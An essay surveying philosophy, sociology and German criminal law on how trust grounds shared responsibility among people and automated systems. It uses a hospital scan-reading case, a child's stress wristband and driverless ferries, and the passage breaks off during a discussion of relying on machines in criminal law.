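# Trust in people and technology as a basis for shared responsibility in automated systems

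## What trust and shared responsibility mean when a machine does part of the work

Many tasks that one trained person used to do alone are now partly automated. A pilot flies with an autopilot, a bank clerk uses a credit score to decide on a loan, and a doctor reads a scan that software has already marked. Nobody involved can check everything the others do, so each depends on the rest, and when the result is bad, several of them have usually contributed to it. Philosophers, sociologists, psychologists and lawyers have asked whether people can fairly share responsibility for work they could not fully check, and what trust has to do with it, but they often use the same words to mean different things.

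### A hospital, a maker, a radiologist and a patient

An imaginary hospital buys a system for reading chest scans. The maker trained it on many old scans, and it labels each new one "suspicious" or "clear". Nobody at the hospital can follow how it chooses a label. A radiologist looks at every scan with the label beside it and signs the report. She has less time for each scan than she used to, because the hospital bought the system to save time. One day the system labels a patient's scan "clear", the radiologist agrees, and the patient goes home with a tumour that another hospital finds eight months later.

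Long before anything went wrong, these parties depended on each other in several directions.

| Who trusts | Whom or what | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Radiologist | A careful look at the scan and an honest report |
| Patient | Hospital | The choice of a system fit for the job |
| Radiologist | System | The first sorting of the scans |
| Radiologist | Hospital | Tests on the hospital's own scanners, and enough time to disagree with the system |
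| Hospital | Maker | Truthful accuracy figures and warnings about known weaknesses |
| Hospital | Radiologist | Her own judgement, not a rubber stamp |
| Maker | Hospital | Use on the right kind of scan, and reports of errors |

Only one row has a machine in the middle column, and people disagree about whether "trust" is the right word there. The patient depends on the maker but has probably never heard of it.

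More checking would reduce some of these dependencies. The radiologist could read every scan from scratch with the system's verdict hidden, but then the system would save her no work. Checking also has a conceptual limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes how, past a certain point, the more one person monitors and constrains another, the less the first can be said to trust the second.

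### Trust, mere reliance and trustworthiness

The table follows a pattern from the philosopher Annette Baier's 1986 paper *Trust and Antitrust*, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. Baier added that B normally has some discretion in looking after C. The patient, for example, does not tell the radiologist how to look at a scan. This discretion has limits, and a babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has gone beyond them, even if the intention was kind.

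Baier's best-known point is that trusting people differs from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habits and not on his good will towards them. People who trust someone, however, can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed", in Baier's words. Reliance can also continue after trust is gone. After someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, customers may have to keep buying there even though they no longer trust the food.

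Philosophers tend to contrast only betrayal and disappointment. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* objects that this leaves out a middle term, being let down. That term is useful in the hospital. A radiologist who looks too quickly at a scan at the end of a long shift lets the patient down. "Betrayal" seems the right word when a maker knew its system missed tumours on certain scanners and kept quiet. Disappointment may be the most that makes sense towards the system itself, as with a broken alarm clock.

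Good will probably doesn't fully explain trust. People trust strangers without assuming the strangers wish them well, and a confidence trickster counts on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. The philosopher Katherine Hawley explained trust by commitment instead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells her example of a person who eats a colleague's leftovers because the colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work. That person merely relies on the colleague. But if the two have made plans to eat together, and the plans amount to a commitment, the person has some reason to feel betrayed if left hungry. Commitment suits organisations better than good will does, because a maker can commit itself in a contract, while it is hard to say what a company's good will would consist of.

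Some accounts of trust, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls risk-assessment views, hold that trusting someone is simply judging the risk of relying on them to be low enough. On these accounts, it makes sense to trust a machine. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) instead describes trusting or distrusting someone as one way of treating them as a person, and leaves open whether an AI system could ever be a person.

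The definition of trust has to be broad to avoid settling this in advance. Trust here means depending on someone or something for a task, while vulnerable to harm, without checking every step. Mere reliance means counting on a thing to work without expecting that it owes you anything. The radiologist's dependence on the system clearly fits this definition of trust, but there is dispute over whether it is more than mere reliance.

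Trust is an attitude, whereas trustworthiness consists of the qualities of a person, organisation or system that make trusting it reasonable. One can exist without the other even when nobody has been careless. Suppose the radiologist studied the maker's trial results, which were good and honest, and the hospital then bought new scanners whose images the system handles badly. Her trust was warranted because she had good evidence that the system would do its task, but the system was not trustworthy on those scanners.

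### What people look for when they trust

Psychologists have studied trust through the words people use for it. In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, Malle and Ullman (2023) describe asking people to place 62 words and phrases, such as "skilled" and "honest", on a scale between trust that an agent can complete a task and trust that it will not put anyone at risk. They expected two clusters and found four: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. In a second study, people sorted 32 such words, along with five unrelated ones, into bins for the four aspects and a bin for "other". Agreement on the top words in each bin ranged from 51% to 88%.

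The resulting questionnaire has four words for each aspect. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) lists "predictable" under reliable, "meticulous" under capable, "candid" under sincere and "has integrity" under ethical. The first two aspects make up performance trust, and the last two make up moral trust. Respondents can also tick "Does Not Fit", which they do more often for simple robots, especially on the moral words.

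*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) applies the scheme to systems whose workings nobody can follow, and separates capability from reliability. A system that reads scans is capable if it can spot a small tumour at all, and reliable if it keeps doing so across patients, scanners and working days. "Sincere" and "ethical" are awkward words for software, but they can describe the maker's sales staff or the hospital's management, and a radiologist who wonders whether she can trust the system may well be thinking of all three.

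The four aspects describe the vocabulary of trust better than they describe how people judge a particular robot or person. In a later study, 92 people sorted 41 terms into categories they chose themselves, and a fifth aspect emerged, benevolence, which is close to Baier's good will. Malle and Ullman added it to the questionnaire. But when people rate an actual agent, their scores on the different aspects tend to rise and fall together, with correlations often above 0.5, and the standard statistical analysis usually finds only two factors. Some evidence suggests that people do distinguish the finer aspects, since news that an agent had been kind changed the benevolence score more than the others. Still, the split between performance and moral trust seems safer to rely on, with the finer aspects serving as a checklist.

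### Five senses of responsibility

"Responsible" is an even looser word than "trust". Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, start from a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and divide moral responsibility into two parts, which leaves five senses:

- Causing. An actor is a cause of the missed tumour if its contribution was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to bring the miss about. It need not be the main cause. The system's verdict, the radiologist's signature and the new scanners may all qualify.
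- Having a duty. Duties come with roles. The radiologist has to look at the scan, and the hospital has to test what it buys.
- Answering. It is reasonable to ask people for their reasons if they were a cause of the outcome, could have chosen otherwise and could have foreseen what would follow.
- Deserving blame. Blame requires all of that, and also that the person fell short of a moral duty or of an ordinary standard of care.
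- Being liable. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. In a negligence case, the patient would have to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and broke it, and that the breach caused a harm within the scope of that duty.

Causing an outcome is necessary for being answerable, blameworthy or liable for it, but never sufficient. NHS England advises staff who investigate patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because people associate it with blame. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overstated if the different senses of responsibility are kept distinct. In their scheme, the scan-reading system can be a cause and have a task, but it has no duties and cannot deserve blame because it cannot choose to act otherwise.

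Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to see that something goes well, while backward-looking responsibility is being answerable, blameworthy or liable for what has happened. *The Food Warden*, a study of responsibility for safety in synthetic biology, explains that failing in a forward-looking duty can be grounds for holding someone responsible afterwards. If the hospital had a duty to retest the system after changing its scanners and did not do so, that omission is a reason to blame it for the missed tumour.

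In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) argues that being responsible means being able to justify one's conduct to the people it affects, and that this should guide people before they act as well as afterwards. Such justification is harder when nobody can follow how a system reaches its results. A radiologist can explain why she used the system but not why it marked a particular scan as clear.

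Shared responsibility, or co-responsibility, means that several parties are responsible for the same outcome, equally or unequally. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* distinguishes cases where several individuals each bear some responsibility from cases where a collective agent, such as the hospital as an organisation, bears it. Buddeberg, following the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, uses a wider concept in which people are jointly responsible for discovering problems and making sure someone is assigned to solve them, even before anyone has divided up the tasks.

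### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in his 1980 article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any of them responsible. The same can happen in the hospital. An engineer set the threshold above which the system flags a scan, a committee chose the supplier, a technician installed the new scanners, a manager shortened the reading time, and the radiologist signed the report.

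Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that a determined search finds more responsible individuals than people expect. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails as an excuse, because if it cleared one person it would clear all the others too. A manager can be responsible for a mistake she didn't foresee if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. But Thompson concedes that the individual shares of blame can still add up to less than the harm. Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors include this gap in their definition of the problem of many hands, which *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews) quotes. They say the problem arises when it is reasonable to hold the collective morally responsible for an outcome but unreasonable to hold any individual responsible for it. Thompson proposes that organisations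 appoint particular people to watch for structural defects and get them changed, so that at the next disaster it is clear who failed to do so.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes a problem that would arise even with one maker and one operator. Matthias argued that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine hands control to the operator through the manual, which specifies what the machine does in normal use. Someone who burns down his own house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. When a machine learns while it works, the maker cannot specify what it will do, because that depends on what it encounters after delivery, so the operator has no adequate description to go by. Matthias concluded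 that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to take on the responsibility. A responsibility gap is therefore a harm for which it seems nobody can fairly be held responsible.

One of Matthias's cases is a system that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias thought it unjust to hold the programmer responsible for a false alarm, because the programmer had done the best thing possible and the machine's limits were known. An experienced pathologist could check every result and take responsibility for it, but the system was meant for places where none is available.

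The argument concerns only responsibility for the particular error, which is less than the phrase "responsibility gap" suggests. Matthias allowed that a manufacturer might still be responsible for selling a machine without proper warnings, and whoever at the hospital decided to buy it may be responsible for that decision. If the maker stopped the scan reader from learning further before delivery, it lacks the feature Matthias stressed most, learning on the job, though its workings are no easier to understand. Matthias also mostly treated moral responsibility and legal liability together, although strict product liability does not depend on anyone's fault. The gap is most plausible for blame, and much less plausible for liability or forward-looking duties.

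The opposite danger is that whoever is nearest gets the blame. Porter and colleagues describe the clinician as a potential "liability sink" who, as the last person in a long chain and often the easiest to sue, may be held liable for the system's faulty recommendation.

### Not knowing how it works, and not knowing what can go wrong

A system is opaque when its users, or even its makers, cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Matthias explained that neural networks are opaque because they store what they have learned as numerical weights spread across the whole network. Nobody can look up what such a network has learned or, more importantly for Matthias, what it has not learned.

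A risk is poorly understood when people don't know what can go wrong or how often. Some risks are uncertain and others are unknown, and van de Poel and Sand point out that people may be unable to learn of a risk until the harm has occurred.

Understanding how a system works is different from knowing how often it fails. A hospital could test its tumour-detection system on ten thousand old scans with known outcomes and learn fairly exactly how often it misses a tumour, without knowing why. A one-page scoring rule that a nurse can work through by hand is transparent, but if nobody has tried it on children, nobody knows how often it fails on them. Opacity does make unknown risks harder to find, because people who cannot see what a network failed to learn must either think of the right test or wait for an accident.

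Opacity also makes it hard to answer for a result, while poor knowledge of the risks makes it hard to say what anyone should have foreseen. *Gone with the Wind*, on contamination from genetically modified crops, adds that poor knowledge of the risks makes wrongdoing and causation hard to judge as well. Good statistics help more with poor knowledge of the risks than with opacity. Matthias remarked that a figure such as "97% of elevators" performing close to their best is no guarantee against error and does not answer the question of responsibility. Similarly, the radiologist can use a known miss rate to decide how far to trust the system, but the rate may not settle who is answerable to a particular patient.

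### The proposal and its rivals

The proposal is that when people and machines divide up work that nobody can check in full, warranted trust among the participants, the machine included, is what makes it possible for them to share responsibility for the result. It builds on Baier's remark that any division of labour requires people to trust one another to do their part. Three other views compete with it:

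- Only people can be trusted, and encouraging trust in machines, as *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) argues, can obscure the responsibility of the people and institutions behind them.
- Responsibility should follow control, so that those who could have changed the outcome answer for it, whoever trusted whom.
- Checks and enforceable duties should replace trust, because they still protect the patient when trust turns out to be misplaced.

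## The case that trust makes shared responsibility possible

The case for trust as the basis of shared responsibility has no single founding text. Sociologists have explained why people need to trust, philosophers have explained how several people can be responsible for one thing, and researchers who study automation have borrowed from both. Put together, the argument goes like this:

1. Nobody can know or check everything in a complicated piece of work, so people divide it up.
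2. They can divide it only if each trusts the others to do their part.
3. Whoever accepts that trust takes on a duty to live up to it.
4. Together, these duties make up shared responsibility for the result.

The argument is stronger as a claim about fairness than as a claim about possibility, because people who distrust each other can still share responsibility. A hospital and the maker of its diagnostic system can both be to blame for a missed tumour even if they constantly audit each other. But the radiologist cannot repeat the maker's trials, and it would be unfair to blame her for not doing so. If her trust in the maker is warranted, she may leave the trials to the maker, which then owes her honest results. Trust moves the duty to someone who can carry it out. The criminal-law principle of reliance is a legal version of this idea.

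### Why divided work needs trust

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, in his 1968 book *Vertrauen* (*Trust*), described trust as a way of reducing complexity. The future holds far more possibilities than anyone can prepare for, and people who trust act as if some of these will not happen. This lets them attempt things that would otherwise be too uncertain. The radiologist, for example, makes no plans for the possibility that the maker invented its trial results. Luhmann thought trust always goes somewhat beyond the evidence. He also thought that people can trust a system, such as money, without trusting anyone in particular, and that they rely on its internal controls because they could not check it themselves.

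The British sociologist Anthony Giddens asked how such trust survives when people barely understand the systems they depend on. In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), he pointed to "access points", where ordinary people meet someone who represents the system. Air passengers know little about engines, but they can see that the cabin crew are calm. The crew help to sustain passengers' trust in air travel as a whole, and a bad experience with them can damage it. In the hospital, the radiologist is the patient's access point to the scan-reading system.

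Luhmann and Giddens are better at explaining why people trust than at showing when they should. For example, a calm steward may reassure passengers but is poor evidence that the engines are sound. Luhmann's later work also casts doubt on the claim that dividing work requires trust. In a 1988 essay, he used "trust" only for cases where people consider the alternatives and choose to take a risk, and "confidence" for cases where they depend on something without considering any alternative. The patient never chose the scan-reading system and may not know it exists, so by this stricter definition much divided work gets done without her trust.

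### How trust creates duties

According to *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, when one party, human or machine, delegates a task to another, both acquire duties. The party that delegates must make sure the other can do the task, and the party that takes it on must be open about its abilities and free to refuse. For example, a hospital that uses an automated system to read scans has to check that the system suits its patients, and the system's maker has to say which scanners it handles badly. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) likewise defines delegation as including a transfer of responsibility and ways of establishing trust between the parties.

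The freedom to refuse is important because trust alone does not seem to create a duty. If a stranger leaves a suitcase next to someone on a railway platform and walks off, that person hasn't agreed to miss a train to guard it. Hawley's account of trust explains why, since the right to expect something comes from a commitment. The radiologist's position is therefore less clear than the maker's, because the maker signed a contract, while the hospital may have imposed the system on the radiologist and cut her reading time without asking.

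She may also be unable to do what the others trust her to do. According to Buddeberg, a human supervisor can take responsibility for an AI system's decisions only if she can understand them, knows the system well enough, can weigh the moral and legal aspects of each case, and has enough time for a proper review. The radiologist lacks at least the understanding and the time. Being trusted therefore creates a duty only for people who could have refused and who have the means to do the job. The scan-reading system cannot accept or refuse anything, so any duties that come with trusting it have to fall on the maker and the hospital.

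### From separate duties to shared responsibility

Giving people separate duties does not automatically create shared responsibility. Suppose the maker tested its system honestly, the technician installed the new scanners correctly, and the radiologist read the scans as carefully as her schedule allowed. If the hospital assigned nobody to retest the system on the new scanners, the patient's tumour can still be missed even though all three did their jobs.

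The German philosopher Hans Lenk wrote about joint "co-responsibility" in technical work. Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, take from him the idea that responsibility is something people attribute to one another. Someone is responsible for an action or its consequences, with regard to something worth protecting, such as health, and by some standard of judgement. Several people can share responsibility for the same outcome in this sense, but this definition doesn't determine who should have thought of the retest.

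Apel's wider concept does cover the retest, because it makes people jointly responsible for noticing unassigned problems. As Buddeberg explains, Apel held that everyone already has this co-responsibility as a member of a community of people who communicate with each other. It is the basis on which people take on particular tasks or hand them over, and it does not replace individual responsibility. Anyone affected may ask for reasons, so there is no one fixed authority to answer to. Buddeberg adds that even onlookers influence an action by accepting or criticising it, and so share responsibility for it to the extent of their power.

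Buddeberg's other source is the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who wrote about sweatshops. Young thought that looking only for someone liable makes it too easy for people to excuse themselves by saying that they didn't know, that they were working for someone else, or that competition left them no choice. Under her "social connection model", everyone who contributes to an unjust system or benefits from it shares responsibility for it. This includes consumers and even the exploited workers, who know the conditions best and have the most reason to change them. Each person's share depends on their position and power, and is mainly a duty to improve things in future.

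Buddeberg applies this to the people who label the data that AI systems learn from. *Feeding the Machine*, a 2024 book by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, describes such workers in East Africa and South-East Asia, often on very short contracts and paid at or below subsistence level. Few people who use the finished systems know about these workers.

Apel and Young make a good case that responsibility can be shared very widely, but Apel derives it from communication and Young from taking part in the same social processes, rather than from trust. On Young's model, a hospital is connected to the people who labelled its training scans even if they have never heard of each other. Trust could still help them act on their shared responsibility, since people who expect to be cheated are hard to organise. This is a more modest role than the proposal gives trust.

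### Noah's wristband

Kropp, a sociologist, and Renner, a child psychiatrist, examine a case in which people, software and sensors depend closely on each other. Buddeberg and Molnár-Gábor (2026) explain in *Introduction* that Kropp and Renner's article and Buddeberg's came out of the same German research network on AI and responsibility. The agreement between the two articles is therefore slightly weaker evidence than it would be if they had come from unconnected researchers.

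The case of a boy called Noah condenses observations from two research projects on video therapy with sensors. Noah had been at kindergarten for a year when Covid-19 reached Germany. He learned to wash his hands and did it so conscientiously that the whole family could rely on him. Two years later, the washing had become a compulsion. He insisted that nobody else use his soap, and eventually that his father use a different sink. After another three years, he is in therapy, and researchers offer him a wristband that measures skin conductance and heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats. When his stress rises, the wristband gives a gentle impulse, and he can try the techniques he has learned before the urge takes over.

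The people involved want different things from the device. The researchers want data on how stress and compulsions are connected, and the therapists want something that helps between weekly 45-minute sessions. Noah wants his sore hands to heal. His mother hopes for a calmer home, while his father worries about depending on a device nobody has fully validated. There is little comparison data for children. The therapists understand little about how the device processes its readings, and they cannot know whether a commercial version would keep the strict data protection of a research project.

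Kropp and Renner use the word "co-agency" for action that people and machines produce together. They think it is a mistake to attribute all deliberate action to the human and all automatic behaviour to the machine. Noah's washing began as a deliberate precaution and became automatic. The wristband's impulse is automatic, but responding to it takes him effort, and its purpose is to help him make conscious decisions again. If the device also learns from use, it may change its thresholds in ways that the therapists find hard to follow.

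Kropp and Renner argue that responsibility cannot be divided by a list written at the start, with the manufacturer responsible for the sensors, the therapists for the treatment and the parents for what happens at home, because the parts change one another in use. The family may learn from the impulses which situations upset Noah and begin to avoid them. The therapists would regard that as a setback, since avoidance feeds his anxiety, even though every item on the list might be working as intended. The developers may have used software libraries with restrictions they don't know about. The algorithm also selects and weighs the readings, so the people who chose the sensors do not fully determine what the therapists see.

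This argument convincingly shows that any such list will be incomplete, but it does not show that the list is useless. The manufacturer can be responsible for calibration from the first day. Kropp and Renner themselves point out that certain people, not the AI, authorise the introduction of an AI system. They call the organisation's decision to introduce it the decisive moment, and someone can answer for that decision before any child puts on a wristband.

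For the problems that a list would miss, they offer seven guidelines:

1. Revisability. Keep the design explainable and open to change, so that early technical choices do not dictate how therapists can treat later patients.
2. Social responsiveness. Watch how automation spreads to other activities. After an intelligent wristband, an intelligent collar for people who deviate from the norm is a smaller step.
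3. Internal and external coherence. Check that the system still fits when circumstances change, whether Noah goes from the classroom to the sports field or his data go from a research server to a commercial cloud.
4. Multicausality. Skin conductance and heart rate variability can give contradictory signals, so developers need well-tested rules for when to send an impulse, and have to keep validating them.
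5. Unintended consequences. The wristband might interrupt Noah during a match, or leave him less aware of his own feelings. Users must remain able to manage without the device, as pilots practise landing without the autopilot, and therapists must be able to judge progress without its data.
6. Precaution. Bring several disciplines together to map interactions and side effects in advance, and make sure that those who are accountable also have the matching control.
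7. Human-centred design. Examine case by case which human and non-human capacities the arrangement enables, restricts or favours.

A clinic could act on some of these guidelines immediately, for example by testing its therapists' judgement with the sensor data hidden, but human-centred design is much vaguer. None of the guidelines says who should do the watching, and Kropp and Renner do not claim to settle how to organise responsibility. This is a weakness because they also warn that therapists, technicians and families may each assume that someone else will take responsibility. Experiments can test whether this happens. Thompson's proposal to appoint particular people to look for structural defects would make the guidelines more useful.

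### Giving the machine a share

Kropp and Renner do not think people can readily delegate responsibility to AI components, because people can deliberately change technology and technology cannot change itself. Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein (2025), in *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, are more willing to assign responsibility to machines. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that responsibility is a role society gives people to encourage good behaviour and discourage bad. If responsibility serves that purpose, free will and intention matter less. They write that an AI system that receives a task "inherits responsibility for outcomes", although humans keep the ultimate responsibility for the whole arrangement.

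Their example is a design by Basti and Giuseppe Vitiello with two safeguards. Developers build ethical constraints into the system's training, so that an automatic trading system, for instance, maximises profit within limits on where the money comes from and goes. A separate program checks each decision against explicit rules before the system acts on it. Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues explain that this program uses symbolic logic, so people can follow its reasoning even when the trading system is opaque.

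The checker seems more useful for trading than for reading scans. Given the right records, a rule can determine whether money came from a forbidden source. But a rule against labelling a scan "clear" when the patient has a tumour helps only if something can already tell whether there is a tumour.

The claim that a machine can take on responsibility is also a limited one. Mälardalen University's research summary *Should AI and Humans Share Responsibility?* describes "task-level responsibility" for jobs such as monitoring or checking decisions, which is neither moral nor legal. A smoke alarm is responsible for detecting smoke in much the same sense. In *Criteria for a Theory of Functional Responsibility for AI as Sociotechnical Systems*, Di Stasio, Buda and Primiero (2026) call the autonomy of AI systems "dubious at best" and conclude that people remain at least partly answerable for what the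 systems do.

Dennett's rationale is also harder to apply to machines. Holding people responsible can improve their behaviour because they care what others think of them, whereas an engineer can retrain a scan-reading system without holding it responsible. Task-level responsibility is a good way to work out which component failed, but it does not increase the number of people who can answer to the patient.

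### Trust in the people around the machine

If a machine cannot be held responsible for its work, trust in it may depend heavily on the people around it. *Towards a master narrative for trust in autonomous systems* (Lindley, Green and colleagues, 2023) draws on a workshop with experts from universities and industry, and describes trust as a "distributed concern" that many parties construct between them.

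Raats, Lund and Brodersen (2024), in *Trust in autonomous vehicles*, found something similar among people with no special expertise. They held seven online workshops with 22 people aged 15 to 75 from a semi-rural area near Gothenburg, and asked how they would share small driverless pods with friends, neighbours or teammates. The participants worried less about the driving than about the other passengers. One said the risks she imagined were being stuck in a small pod with someone who smelled of alcohol or tried to touch her. Teenagers said they sat near the bus driver because the driver could hear what a stranger said to them and throw the stranger off. Parents counted on the driver to notice if a child failed to get off at school.

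The usual description of driving a bus includes none of this. If a company replaces the driver with software that only drives, it removes several unwritten protections, along with the passengers' access point to the transport system. The participants suggested replacements, including a screen link to a human, emergency stop buttons, cameras and closed groups of passengers. None of them had ridden in a pod, though, and people in a workshop about sharing were bound to discuss strangers. Raats and colleagues suggest that trust can be seen as the foundation of systems made up of people and technology. Their evidence better supports a narrower claim, that people judge an unfamiliar machine partly by who will be there when something goes wrong.

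*The Ecosystem of Trust (EoT)* (Glomsrud and Bach, 2023) maps these relations for a ferry in Trondheim, Norway, imagined as running without a crew. Passengers trust everyone else to keep them safe. Manufacturers trust their suppliers to deliver what they claim, and passengers to use the ferry as intended. Regulators and investors trust the manufacturers to follow the rules. The risks are very uneven, since passengers could be injured or killed, manufacturers could face liability, and investors could lose money.

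The map fits the stepwise argument well, because trust runs in many directions and each line of trust brings an expectation that someone should meet. But Glomsrud and Bach do not think trust is enough. They want people to keep following safety checks even when they already trust each other, and they consider assurance, the systematic collection and communication of evidence, a prerequisite. They work for DNV, a company that provides assurance, so their claim that assurance is the only proven way to foster the right kind of trust deserves some caution.

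### Which comes first?

Kropp and Renner also write that trust would not be possible unless people assumed responsibility and attributed it to each other. This seems right. The radiologist can trust the maker's accuracy figures partly because someone at the maker has to answer for them. But if trust needs people to assign responsibility first, it is hard to see how trust could make responsibility possible, as the stepwise argument claims.

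The argument is circular partly because it uses "responsibility" for two things. One is the specific duties that specific people must have for trust to be possible. The other is the responsibility that several people share for a result none of them fully controls, which the proposal is meant to explain. The specific duties could come before trust, and shared responsibility after it. This removes the contradiction, but trust is then no longer the foundation, and a defender of the proposal has to explain where these duties came from.

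A better reply is that trust and responsibility build each other in small steps. The hospital could start by running the scan-reading system for three months with its results hidden, while the maker is responsible only for its published accuracy figures. If the figures prove accurate, the hospital could let the system sort the easiest scans and take responsibility for auditing a sample of them. Each duty requires only a little trust, and fulfilling it is a reason to risk a slightly larger one.

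Glomsrud and Bach tell an invented story that works in the same way. Bob refuses to try the driverless ferry because his friend Alice felt unsafe on it. Then a new colleague, Carol, who helped to develop the ferry, explains its safety mechanisms to him, and he decides to try it. On board he sees a safety certificate. When the waves get bigger, a remote operator announces that this is normal and that the ride will soon be calmer, and it is. Bob now has grounds to try to change Alice's mind.

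The reply explains how trust and responsibility can grow if mistakes come to light quickly, but in the hospital they may not. The missed tumour took eight months to appear, and by then the hospital could have given the system several more tasks because of a record that only looked clean.

The reply also doesn't explain what could justify the first step, when someone has to rely on a duty before anyone has a record of fulfilling one. Luhmann's observation that trust goes beyond the evidence describes this step but doesn't justify it. Bob's first trip was reasonable only because others had already taken on duties, inspected the ferry and issued a certificate. Apel answers that co-responsibility already exists whenever people communicate, before they assign any task. But this puts shared responsibility before trust, the reverse of the order in the proposal.

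Trust and responsibility may also both depend on something else. In the opening chapter of *Trust, Responsibility, and Digital Governance* (Bücker, Düwell and colleagues, 2026), Andreas Kaminski, Marcus Düwell and Philipp Richter argue that reasonably trusting a system and accepting responsibility for it require the same ability to judge whether the system is worthy of trust and whether people can use it responsibly. For this, people must understand at least in principle how it works and how it bears on the values at stake. This is a demanding requirement, given that the argument starts from the fact that nobody can know everything. The editors make it more realistic by comparing it to driving, where a responsible driver needs some skill and judgement but not a mechanic's knowledge. The radiologist might reach the driver's level with training and time. A patient whose scan is among the first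 that a new system reads lacks this ability and has no smaller step to try first, so other people must already have accepted responsibility for the system before she can reasonably trust it.

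## The rule in criminal law that one may rely on others

Criminal lawyers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland use a rule called the *Vertrauensgrundsatz*, or principle of reliance, which some English writers call the principle of trust. People who act carefully may normally count on others to do the same, and need not prepare for every mistake they might make. If someone else's carelessness then causes harm, a person who relied on them has not been negligent. The rule is a form of permissible risk, meaning danger that society accepts for the sake of useful activities. Courts have applied it to people for decades, but lawyers disagree about whether it can cover machines.

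### Crossroads and operating theatres

The rule comes from road traffic. In *Das erlaubte Vertrauen im Strafrecht* (*Permitted Trust in Criminal Law*), Bautista Pizarro (2017) describes how German traffic law moved from a principle of mistrust to one of trust. Under the principle of mistrust, drivers with right of way have to expect cars to pull out of every side road. Under the principle of trust, they can slow down a little and carry on, and if a car pulls out and hits them, its driver is at fault. Without such a rule, traffic would barely move. But Italy's Court of Cassation at first rejected reliance on others as a defence in traffic cases.

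Lawyers later extended the rule to medicine, manufacturing and building projects. In 1979, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided that an anaesthetist may rely on the surgeon to coordinate the surgical work properly with the anaesthetic. This probably helps the patient too, since an anaesthetist who kept checking the surgeon's work would have less attention for the patient's breathing.

In a hierarchy, the person at the top has to do more to qualify for this protection. A chief physician may rely on junior doctors and nurses if he or she has chosen suitable people, instructed them and organised the work sensibly. The junior staff are responsible for what they do independently. Both levels can be negligent in the same operation, so a hierarchy tends to increase the number of people responsible.

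Bautista Pizarro justifies the rule by arguing that a free society has to let people plan what they do, and that they can plan only if the law allows them to treat each other as responsible for using their freedom with care. The rule doesn't assume that people are usually careful, which would be doubtful on many roads, but expecting care from others still needs some basis in the facts at the time.

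She also argues that the rule matters only for people who already have some duty to make up for others' mistakes. A hospital visitor has no duty to correct the surgeon and so needs no permission to trust her. The anaesthetist does have such a duty, and the rule suspends it while the surgeon gives no cause for concern. On this account, trust limits duties that already exist. This counts against the idea that trust is the foundation of shared responsibility, but it supports the weaker claim that trust makes a division of duties fair.

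The rule is also better suited to separating responsibility than to sharing it. People answer only for their own negligence, and German law does not recognise complicity in negligent crimes. If two people were careless, each can be guilty, and neither can plead that the other's care would have prevented the harm. But if several people each did their job properly and the harm came from the way their work combined, nobody is criminally liable.

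### When reliance ends

A waiter who unknowingly serves a poisoned meal is not liable for the customer's death, even if he had often wished the customer dead. This changes if the waiter had reason to think the cook capable of poisoning someone. One may no longer rely on another person when there are concrete signs that they will not act properly. Knowing that people sometimes make mistakes is not such a sign, since otherwise the rule would never apply.

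Sometimes a person's condition, age or inexperience is enough to show that others cannot rely on them. A driver cannot count on a drunk man or a small child at the kerb to wait for the green light, and a surgeon cannot treat an obvious beginner like an experienced assistant.

Supervisors have less room to rely on others. A supervisor whose job is to catch other people's mistakes cannot use as a defence that they trusted those people not to make any. But the duty to supervise also has limits, because otherwise whoever is at the top would be liable for everything. In 1990, the Federal Court of Justice considered these limits in a case about a leather spray that had made customers ill. The company's directors had divided the business among themselves, but the court held that each remained responsible for the company as a whole and had to step in when the danger became apparent. It still judged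 each director by what they knew or should have known and could have done.

A more controversial exception is that people who have been careless themselves generally cannot rely on others to compensate for it. Suppose a driver is slightly over the speed limit when another car runs a red light and hits him, and the crash would also have happened at the legal speed. Denying him the protection of the rule would hold him responsible for a crash that his speeding did not contribute to. Bautista Pizarro discusses this as a difficulty for the view that permission to trust is a reward for good behaviour.

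### May people rely on machines?

Drivers already rely on machines. They might check their tyres before a long trip, but inspecting the brakes and engine every day would make driving impractical. The German criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf would extend the principle of reliance to automated systems, so that people could assume a system follows the rules and has suitable safeguards until there are signs of trouble, such as a warning from the maker, reports in the press or odd behaviour. The case for this is strongest when a system has worked well for a long time and makes fewer mistakes than people, who get tired and upset.

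Judges have been more cautious. In a 2007 civil case, the Munich Local Court held a driver liable for damage caused while using a parking sensor, which had given no warning because of a hollow space. The court reasoned that drivers may not depend on such technology alone and must check with their own eyes that the way is clear.

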